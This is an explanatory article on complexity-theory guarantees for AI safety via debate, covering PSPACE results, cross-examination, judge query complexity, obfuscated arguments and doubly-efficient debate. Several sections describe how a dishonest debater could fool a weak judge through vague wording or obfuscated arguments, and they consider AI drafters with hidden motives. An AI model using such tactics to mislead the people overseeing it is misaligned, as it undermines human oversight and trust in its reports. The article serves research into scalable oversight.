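# Complexity-theory guarantees for AI debate and whether language-model experiments can test them

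## Debate as a game with a limited judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and computer scientists have since tried to prove which questions such a judge can decide correctly. Their theorems belong to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory solving a problem takes.

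### Work that nobody can afford to check

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they approve of. This works only as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when they can't. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists debate among the most promising candidate solutions.

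*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) discusses a language model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but no developer could pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example. The problem is worse if the drafter has its own motives. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but wrote New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. Debate would add a second drafter, as good a lawyer as Moses, to oppose him.

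### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who has won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

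The last step makes the game zero-sum. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the debaters gain nothing by cooperating. The verdicts serve mainly as a reward signal during training. After training, Irving and colleagues would let the system state its answer without a debate. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running debates without a human and trust the first debater's output unless the second points out a flaw.

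Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may feel certain after any of these statements but be wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the verdict. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bob's answer had already beaten her original one.

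Technical disputes can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical debate over a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a library. The change's author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to look up a version number but doesn't have to read the rest of the code.

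The full case for an answer is a tree of every possible point, every reply to it, and every reply to those replies, which is too large for any human to read. A debate follows one path through the tree, and the hope is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole. In Go, for example, the best opening move depends on an astronomical number of continuations, but a novice can count the score at the end of one game between strong players. How much one game or debate reveals depends on the players' skill. Irving and colleagues also rest the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

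### Solve, check, answer objections

To work out how much debate can expand the range of questions a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues model the human judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. Its running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube, which is the usual way to formalize "feasible". H reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false.

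If H has to answer the question q alone, it can handle problems in the class P, such as adding up an invoice. These are the problems that an algorithm can *solve* in polynomial time.

Seating wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table is harder. Nobody knows a method that is always fast when there are many guests and many feuds, but anyone can check a finished plan by looking for enemies at each table. NP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can *check* a proposed solution. In symbols, the question is whether ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that the checker H accepts some x, called a witness. Here the witness is a seating plan.

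Suppose a buyer wants a contract that leaves the supplier no way out. Alice can propose a wording x, but the judge can't rule out loopholes just by reading it, since a loophole might depend on an unlikely combination of events and clauses, and there are too many combinations to list. Bob can search for a loophole, and if he offers a supposed one, y, the judge can check whether it works. The wording is good only if every y fails. A good wording therefore exists when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that for some x, the judge sides with Alice whatever y Bob offers. Problems like this, where the judge has to *check a solution against objections*, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further level of the hierarchy adds one more move, so that Alice can reply to Bob's objection, Bob can object to her reply, and so on.

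| Moves before the verdict | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, second level of the hierarchy |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP, level n |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | The same pattern, with more moves | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Working out who wins a debate under optimal play, where each debater uses the best strategy available against the other, is a problem of this kind. If a debate has 20 statements, each picked from 1,000 possible sentences, there are 10⁶⁰ possible debates. Checking them one at a time would take impossibly long, but the computer would need to store only the current line of 20 statements and how far it had got through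 the options at each point.

The alternating formula describes the debate. There is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice, and so on, until H gives the verdict. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. Irving and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that debate under optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, though they call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their point is that, in principle, the limit is set by the strength of the debaters rather than by the judge.

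### Human judgement as an oracle

H is an ordinary algorithm whose code anyone could read. Because human judgement can't be inspected this way, the later theorems treat it as an oracle O, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a researcher planning a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Much of the plan is mechanical, such as keeping only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. But the plan also excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, which takes judgement about each study. In the formal model, the plan is a program, and each judgement about whether a study is clearly flawed is a query to the oracle O. Executing the researcher's plan corresponds to P with access to O, while asking an AI system to devise its own plan and justify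 it, so that someone can check both, corresponds to NP with access to O.

This gives a way to measure human effort by counting the judge's queries to O. The debaters may query O too, but in practice their queries stand for predictions of what a person would say, which take no human time.

The oracle also explains why there are two debaters. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is valid (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). Theorems on debate call the debaters "provers" and the judge a "verifier". The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover is enough for everything in PSPACE, but its proof rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials, which requires access to the computation's inner workings. An oracle is a black box, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that the result is false once computations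 may consult one. With two competing provers, the verifier can again handle everything in PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate*, the paper by Chen and colleagues, uses only one prover but needs extra assumptions, such as that a small fraction of wrong oracle answers never changes the result.

Treating people as a black box limits what protocols built on splitting claims into sub-claims can achieve, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. A more worrying problem is that this black box, O, is right by definition.

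A protocol counts as correct when its verdict matches the one that unlimited consultation of O would give, so a correct protocol reproduces any mistake that people share. In the 2023 paper, O's answers can be random, with each drawn independently. This covers judges who give inconsistent answers, but not a bias that most judges share, and UK AISI lists systematic human error as an open problem.

### Completeness and soundness

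Suppose debater A argues that the answer to a question is yes and debater B that it is no. A debate protocol, meaning the rules of the debate together with the judge's procedure, needs two guarantees. Completeness is the guarantee that a debater defending a true claim can win. Soundness is the guarantee that a debater defending a false claim loses, or gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put numbers on both in the 2023 paper:

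- Completeness c: if the right answer is yes, an honest A gets the judge to say yes with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness s: if the right answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability that the judge says yes to at most s, whatever A does.

They require c to be above one half and s below it. Any fixed gap is enough, because the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. With c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, the majority of 101 independent debates is wrong less than 0.4% of the time.

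Soundness and completeness are useful only together, because a judge who rejects every claim is perfectly sound and one who accepts every claim is perfectly complete.

### How guarantees differ

Completeness and soundness guarantees can differ greatly between theorems, depending largely on how much computing power the debaters are assumed to have. Irving and colleagues give them unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can find any flaw that exists. Real systems have limited computing power, and Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than making the argument up. The 2023 definition therefore limits the honest debater to polynomial time but gives its opponent unlimited computation. In the 2026 prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the honest critic's computation relative to that of the debater it has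 to beat.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, properly motivated to debate, one of them truthful. The 2023 definition does not assume equal ability, since it allows the dishonest side to be vastly stronger. The objection about truthfulness is stronger, because completeness and soundness describe what happens when one side plays honestly, and whether it will do so depends on its incentives.

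Guarantees also differ in the questions they cover. A worst-case guarantee holds for every question, while an average-case guarantee holds over a distribution, such as the pool from which a developer draws training questions, and permits failure on a small share of them. A protocol that is right on 99% of 10,000 contract clauses is wrong on 100 of them, and a drafter like Moses needs only a few of those errors. An average-case guarantee for one pool of questions also doesn't carry over to a different pool.

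The remaining difference is whether one strategy works against every opponent. A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the other player does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other, the follower, will choose the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a follower who has seen the leader's move can always beat it, yet no single move beats all three. In debate, a dominant-strategy guarantee gives the honest critic one strategy that works against every liar, while a Stackelberg guarantee gives the critic a good reply to each liar, but possibly a different reply each time. Li and colleagues regard the Stackelberg guarantee as a much weaker condition. They also say that training towards dominant strategies is more stable in practice, but their proofs do not establish this claim about stability.

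### What a theorem of this kind asserts

Each of these results applies when the problem has the required structure, the debaters have the required computing power, and the judge follows the rules. Under those conditions, the proof establishes that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that any existing model has found it or would find it.

Irving and colleagues hope, but do not prove, that self-play training will settle near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone. They write that training might fail if the debaters learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy that appears. The gap between theory and practice is wider still for prompted debaters, language models that researchers tell to debate but do not train to win. Researchers often compare these models' debates with consultancy,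 where a single model argues for an assigned answer. The result of a debate between prompted models does not show which side would win under perfect play, just as the score of a Go game between two beginners does not.

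## Debate between debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge H for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements always gives the right answer. The theorem places no limit on the debaters' computation.

### Why the theorem is true

The proof starts from a known fact about PSPACE. For every problem in the class there is a polynomial-time H and a number of moves n such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

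∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

The debater with the right answer can force a win. If the formula is true, Alice, who argues for yes, can win whatever Bob does. If it is false, its negation is true. Negation swaps the quantifiers to give ∀x₀ ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H = 0, so whatever Alice plays, Bob can choose replies that make H return 0.

Most of the proof consists of the known fact, which is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines that can switch between checking whether *some* choice leads to a yes and checking whether *every* choice does. They proved that in polynomial time these machines can decide exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can decide with polynomial memory.

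One way to see why is to take a program with 100 bits of memory. The memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. If the program runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever, so any answer it gives comes within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. No judge could follow a run of that length, but a judge can referee an argument about it:

1. Alice claims that the program ends in a state that means "yes", and she writes down the 100 bits that she says are in memory halfway through the run.
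2. Bob picks the half of the run that he disputes.
3. Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half, Bob picks again, and they continue.
4. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge runs that step.

If Alice's original claim is false, no midpoint she names can make both halves true, so Bob always has a false half to pick. If her claim is true, she names the real midpoints, so Bob never finds a false half. Each midpoint corresponds to an ∃ in the formula, and each of Bob's choices corresponds to a ∀.

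PSPACE includes many kinds of problems. Irving and colleagues give the examples of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, and counting a huge collection of objects when a judge can check any one of them.

### Counting primes by halving

Their worked example of counting uses prime numbers. In a small case, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

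She has to split the range in two and give a count for each half, and her two counts have to add up to seven. The true counts are four for the numbers from 0 to 7 and two for the numbers from 8 to 15, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Say she claims four and three. Bob disputes the three, Alice splits the upper half again, and the debate runs like this:

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
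|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 only | 0 | 1 |

After four halvings, the claim about 16 numbers has become the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 = 3 × 5 and gives the win to Bob. If Alice had hidden the error in the lower half instead, she would have ended up with a false claim about some other number, so her only safe opening claim is six.

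The judge's work grows very slowly with the size of the range. A debate about the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ halves the range 100 times, and the judge does 100 additions and one primality test. The fastest known algorithm for the exact count needs roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion.

To pick the false half each time, Bob has to know the true counts, so he needs the results of the calculation that was too long for the judge. The theorem assumes he has those results, without limiting the computation needed to get them.

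The halving game also depends on each step having one correct result. Irving and colleagues point out that it therefore fails for simulations that involve chance. If Alice claims that a fair coin landed heads 1,000 times in a row, Bob can narrow the dispute down to a single toss, but heads is a plausible result for a single toss. Alice can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues expect that real debaters couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if the process is chaotic.

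### From the formula to a human judge

A human judge, unlike H, can be wrong, so the case for debate still needs the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues had a little evidence for it from an informal game. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. For example, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument continues until it reaches a pixel that settles it. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play, but they left formal trials with people for later, and their one measured experiment used a classifier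 of handwritten digits as the judge. Honesty is also easier to defend in the photograph game than on many real questions, because every dispute ends at a pixel that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues say that one could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

People have biases that H lacks. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' skill is the only practical limit. No one knows whether people are above that threshold. In case they aren't, Irving and colleagues propose remedies such as taking a majority vote of several judges and training people to judge better.

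A judge may also not understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the *first* mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Because she calls it the first, she can't attack anything earlier, which stops her from switching from one objection to the next. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one inference: if every left adjoint is unique, and this object is a left adjoint, then this object is unique. The judge can check this inference without knowing what a left adjoint is.

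Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and the unease is justified because the judge has to follow a verbal formula without understanding what would make it fail. A debate could also run to 100 statements when a person can hold only three in mind at once. The PSPACE theorem still holds for a judge who sees only a few statements at a time, because H can check one small piece of a record at a time. But people might make more mistakes when judging this way.

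### Cross-examination

A team at OpenAI ran debates between people in late 2019, using physics puzzles that confuse most non-experts. Dishonest debaters often won by being vague. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) describes this tactic and proposes a rule against it.

In a small case from their sample debate, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. She argues that three of them are no greater than 5, which is true, and that two more lie "between 5 and 10". If Bob objects that only 7 lies there, Alice says that "between" includes 5. If he objects that she has now counted 5 twice, she says that "between" excludes 5. Neither reading supports her whole argument, but she can choose whichever one answers Bob's latest objection.

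If a phrase has only two possible meanings, Bob could explain the ambiguity to the judge. In a puzzle about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, for example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and the answer depended on which was meant. Explaining is harder when many terms are unclear and the judge will read only a few hundred characters.

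The new rule lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved when she made her statement. The copy has not seen what came afterwards, so it doesn't know which answer would help Alice. Bob asks it whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it says yes, he attacks the addition, and if it says no, he attacks the claim that the range contains two primes. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

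Copying also lets debate decide problems outside PSPACE. Without it, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because working out who wins under optimal play is itself a PSPACE problem. In the halving game, this limit appears when the program's memory is larger than anything the judge could read. Alice can write out a midpoint of 100 bits, but she can only describe one this large loosely. Some states that fit her description agree with the first half of the run and others agree with the second, but none agree with both, so Bob cannot say which half is false until he knows which state she means.

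Barnes and colleagues show that with cross-examination, debate can decide every problem in NEXP. These are the problems where a yes answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it.

The argument treats the whole run of the program as an enormous table, with a row for each step and a column for each cell of memory. Nobody writes the table down. Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate what is in a given cell at a given step. Even if the table has 2⁵⁰ rows and 2⁵⁰ columns, 100 bits are enough to name a cell. There are two cases:

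- The copies usually agree about every cell. Then Alice has in effect committed herself to one complete table. Since her claim is false, some step in that table must break the program's rules, and Bob directs the debate to the few cells involved.
- The copies disagree about some cell, or Alice later departs from what they said. Then Bob asks several of them the same question and shows the judge the conflicting answers.

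The judge compares only a few cells, but Bob must be able to find one bad step among 2⁵⁰ and know in advance how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify the second requirement by making the debaters copies of the same system.

Barnes and colleagues also worry about training. A dishonest debater benefits when its own copies agree with one another and its opponent cannot predict them, but the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to two pairs playing rock-paper-scissors when all four players are copies of each other. Partners lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot signal in secret. Barnes and colleagues think a game like this has no equilibrium, in which case self-play would have no stable strategy to settle on.

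### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a very long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how much of the transcript a judge could skip.

They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate combined that a judge has to read to reach the correct verdict under the best possible protocol. The judge can choose each bit based on the bits already read, and the honest debater must be able to force the correct verdict against any opponent. The definition does not limit how much the debaters write.

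If the answer can depend on any of the n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible values of those bits, and these positions must include all n bits of the question. For a question of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

The upper limit comes from having one debater show all the work. Suppose a circuit computes f. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each combining two bits into one by a rule such as AND or OR. The debate runs as follows:

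1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or else accepts the computation and points to the final result.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, then the value that Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks them against the rule for the gate.

If the circuit has about a million gates, Bob names one with 20 bits and the judge reads three more, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. In general, DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this method cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning a copy of a debater.

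They also give a bound that depends on the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The debaters start at the output gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, and the judge reads the whole path. If the circuit is shallow, the judge reads only a few bits. But for a circuit with n² gates and depth n, the judge would read about n bits, compared with 2 log n + 3 when Alice writes out every gate.

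Their main theorem applies the same method to the judge. For any problem in PSPACE, the 2018 theorem gives a debate with a polynomial-time judge that decides it. In the new protocol, the debaters hold that debate, and then Alice writes out every step of the original judge's computation on the transcript. Bob points to a wrong step if there is one, and the new judge checks only that step. The original judge's computation has polynomially many steps, and the logarithm of that number is O(log n), so the new judge reads O(log n) bits.

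The converse holds too, with one adjustment. A judge who reads O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many positions. The debaters can drop the rounds that this judge never reads, and a table of polynomial size can record the judge's whole procedure. That table may be different for each length of question, with no general method for producing it. Complexity theorists write "/poly" for a class in which the computer receives an extra string of this kind, one for each input length. The exact statement is therefore

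PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

So if debate can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads a tiny fraction of the transcript. The O notation omits a constant that matters in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries however complex the problem is, but 20 is the lower limit. If the original judge's computation took n² gates, the same construction would need 43 queries.

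*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that a judge who flips O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that randomness barely helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log n − 3 bits when the answer depends on the whole question. The results are compatible because Condon and colleagues count only the bits read from the debate, while DQC also counts those read from the question.

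If some problem in NP requires the judge to read even a few bits more than log n, the upper bound makes proving it at least as hard as a central open problem about circuits. Suppose someone proved that a problem in NP has a DQC of at least log n + 6. Since DQC is at most log(size) + 3, the problem would need circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, and improving such bounds is notoriously difficult. For a question of 1,024 bits, where a judge must read at least 10 bits, it would be a breakthrough to prove that some problem in NP requires 16 (strictly, the proof has to cover all lengths).

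A judge who reads only a few bits can still have a lot of work to do. In the proof, the judge looks up one gate whose rule everybody knows. In a debate over a contract, the single step in dispute might be whether a court would read a clause as a waiver, and a lawyer could spend days deciding that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number of bits the judge reads changes when the judge has to consult human judgement, and whether debates between real language models show anything like logarithmic scaling.

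These results also leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. If a circuit is small enough to write out, Bob needs no unusual ability, since he can recompute the gates one by one until he finds a wrong one. But he first has to win a debate about something he could not compute in any reasonable time when the question is one of the harder problems in PSPACE.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

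Let N be the product of two large primes, and suppose Alice claims that N is prime. Alice and Bob both know that the claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors.

Alice argues that if N had a factor other than 1 and itself, it would have one no larger than √N. She divides the numbers from 2 to √N into q intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. If all q claims were true, N would be prime. Exactly one of them is false, because the smaller of N's two prime factors lies in exactly one interval. Bob would have to locate that prime to know which claim to dispute, but neither he nor Alice knows where it is, and nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find it.

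An unlimited Bob would factor N and pick the right interval every time. A limited Bob has to guess, and he is right with probability 1/q. Alice then divides the interval he chose into q smaller ones, and he guesses again. After d levels, the chance that he is still following the interval with the factor in it is

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = 1/q^d.

With 10 intervals at each of six levels, his chance of guessing right every time is one in a million. Once he guesses wrong, everything Alice still has to defend is true, and she wins.

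In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that people have tried to factor for decades. Halving the range of possible factors until one number is left takes about 1,024 levels, so a random challenger would succeed about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates. They call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can feasibly find it. Prime counting has the same weakness when the debaters can only estimate the count over a large range, because Alice can split a small error between the two halves so that neither looks wrong.

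The judge can't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob insists that there is a hidden flaw, because Alice can make the same claim about Bob's argument. Bob says that a standard test shows N to be composite, that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies that the test is always right about composite numbers. Alice can reply, as Bob did, that one of these steps must be wrong but she can't tell which. A judge who rejects every long argument whose opponent claims a flaw will therefore reject honest arguments too, but if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, Alice's false proof wins.

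Checking a few steps barely helps, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. To tell the arguments apart, the judge must check enough steps to have a good chance of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano observe that anyone who can do that many checks could instead have both debaters write out their full arguments and use a model trained to imitate a human checker to check them, without holding a debate.

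They think a sensible judge could handle factoring itself. A proof that a test works looks very different from a claim to have searched an astronomical number of candidates, and a judge could learn to distrust such claims. But they worry that people can build obfuscated arguments without that giveaway, and they offer a recipe for doing so in formal logic.

Suppose F is false. Alice picks a statement A that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false, and claims two things: that A is true, and that A implies F. One of the two must be false, since together they would prove F, but nobody knows which. To defend A, she picks another fifty-fifty statement B and claims

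- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend "A implies F", she picks a third such statement C and claims

- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of these four claims is false. If A is true, the first two hold, and whether C is true determines which of the last two is false. If A is false, the last two hold, and whether B is true determines which of the first two is false. As far as either debater can tell, each of the four is false with probability 1/4. Alice can repeat the move as often as she likes. After d rounds there are 2^d claims, each with a 1/2^d chance of being the false one. This is the factoring result with q = 2, except that Alice needs only a supply of statements that neither debater can settle, rather than a special fact about prime numbers.

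Random checks work better on arguments that can tolerate some errors. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion can be false only if at least 100 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, a single random check has at least a 10% chance of finding an error, and 44 checks have a more than 99% chance. If instead a single wrong step can make the conclusion false, 44 checks have less than a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough that a few mistakes don't change its conclusion. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

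In complexity terms, the loss is large. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This class contains the problems where one prover sends a single polynomial-length proof and the judge checks it in polynomial time using coin flips. MA is close to NP, which is only one level up the hierarchy that led to PSPACE. A long exchange of objections and replies no longer lets the judge decide harder problems, although it can still reduce how much of the proof a person has to read.

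Such arguments came up in Barnes's experiments with human debaters. In a debate about water squirting from two pipes, the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle. The honest side was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong, because it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the flaw in the argument. By the end of 2020, the researchers thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts would find the flaws.

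Part of the difficulty is that experts often can't pass on their knowledge in the form they hold it. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because a certain way of setting up the problem has worked many times before. To persuade a layperson, the physicist has to replace that experience with a long chain of elementary steps, and the same experience may not help the physicist find a mistake in someone else's chain. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this. Later protocols either have a debater write out every step, as in doubly-efficient debate, or restrict which arguments count, as in prover-estimator debate.

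## Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove the 2018 theorem's assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, while still allowing its opponent unlimited power. The method is called doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less.

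Researchers first studied proofs of this kind for delegated computing, in which someone with a weak computer hands a long program to an untrusted server and wants to check the result without rerunning it. Debate adds human judgement, which the program gets by consulting the oracle O. Let M be a program that answers a question in T steps, some of which consult O. Running M with real people could take up to T human answers. The aim is a debate in which the number of human answers the judge needs does not depend on T.

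### One wrong step

The researcher's plan for reviewing studies on caffeine and learning is a program of this kind. Suppose for now that everyone agrees on which studies are clearly flawed, so that O always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that the plan, if carried out correctly, ends in "yes, caffeine helps", and Bob disputes this. The debate runs much like the one over a circuit, except that some of the steps are human judgements.

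1. Alice writes a record of the whole run. It contains every mechanical step and, for every judgement, the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, together with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes that one step, asking a person if the step is a judgement. If Alice's entry was right she wins, and otherwise Bob does.

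If Alice's claim is true, she writes down the real run, and any entry that Bob names will pass. If her claim is false, her record ends differently from the real run. Bob carries out the plan himself, compares his record with hers from the top, and names the first entry that differs. The entries before it are all correct, so Alice's entry doesn't follow from them.

Suppose the plan covers 5,000 studies and Alice has marked one sound study as flawed to get the result she wants. Bob points to that study, and the judge asks one person one question about it instead of asking about all 5,000.

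Alice can't use her unlimited computing power to hide the error, because the record has a fixed length and the judge can check each entry from a few others. This also stops the obfuscated argument that a number has no factors. "There is no factor in this interval" is too large a claim to count as a step, so Alice would have to write out the individual divisions, about 2¹⁰²⁴ of them for RSA-2048.

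By Theorem 5.3 in the paper, if M decides a problem in time T and each question to O is l bits long, there is a debate that the honest side always wins. In this debate, each honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(l log T) time and at most one human answer. The logarithm comes mostly from the length of the address Bob gives for an entry.

Cross-examination, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, includes the judge's right to skip the rest of the record. Without cross-examination, they use the halving game. Bob can now find the false half without special powers, by running M from each of the two starting points. The judge's time grows with S log T, where S is the amount of memory M uses. With a single prover and no oracle, the best known method takes time proportional to S² (times a power of log T), and nobody knows whether the S² can be reduced to S.

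Doubly-efficient debate makes honest play feasible, but for a smaller range of problems. The honest debater has to run every step of M, so the theorem is useful only when T is feasible, which excludes most of PSPACE.

It does extend to problems in NP with access to O, such as the version of the caffeine question in which Alice devises the plan herself. Her plan and its justification form the witness, and M becomes the program that checks the justification line by line and carries out the plan. The rest of the debate goes as before, and the judge still checks one step.

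The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has the witness, here a good plan, and does not count the computation needed to find it. That search may be infeasible even if checking a plan is easy. If Alice offers a bad plan when a good one exists, Bob will expose it and the verdict will be no, although the right answer is yes. A loss for Alice is therefore only weak evidence that no good plan exists, although a win is good evidence for her plan.

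### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study is clearly flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a query to O as asking a randomly chosen person for their opinion, so O returns "yes" with some probability. Developers already treat human ratings this way when they use them to train language models.

Alice can no longer just write down an answer for each study. If a quarter of people would call a study sound, "sound" is a plausible answer, and she could choose whichever plausible answer suited her at every step. So she has to state probabilities, and chance picks the answers:

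1. Alice states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 0.75.
2. Each side picks a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.9 and 0.45 give 0.35.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the record says "flawed", and otherwise it says "not flawed". The debate moves on to the next step with that answer in place.
4. At any step, Bob may stop the debate and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 0.75, and Bob wins if it isn't.
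5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

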